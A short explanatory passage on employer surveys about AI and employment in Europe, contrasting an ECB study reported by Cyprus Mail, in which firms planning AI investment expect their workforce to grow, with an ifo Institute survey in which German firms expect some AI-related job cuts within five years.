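Surveys of employers cover more countries but measure plans instead of outcomes. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), European firms that planned to invest in AI were more likely than others to expect their workforce to grow over the following year, even after the ECB's researchers accounted for the firms' other investment plans. This may be because growing firms are more willing to try new technology.

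Over a longer horizon, many German companies expect AI to lead to some job cuts within five years, according to a survey by the Munich-based ifo Institute. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a firm may need extra people to introduce a system that later lets it employ fewer.
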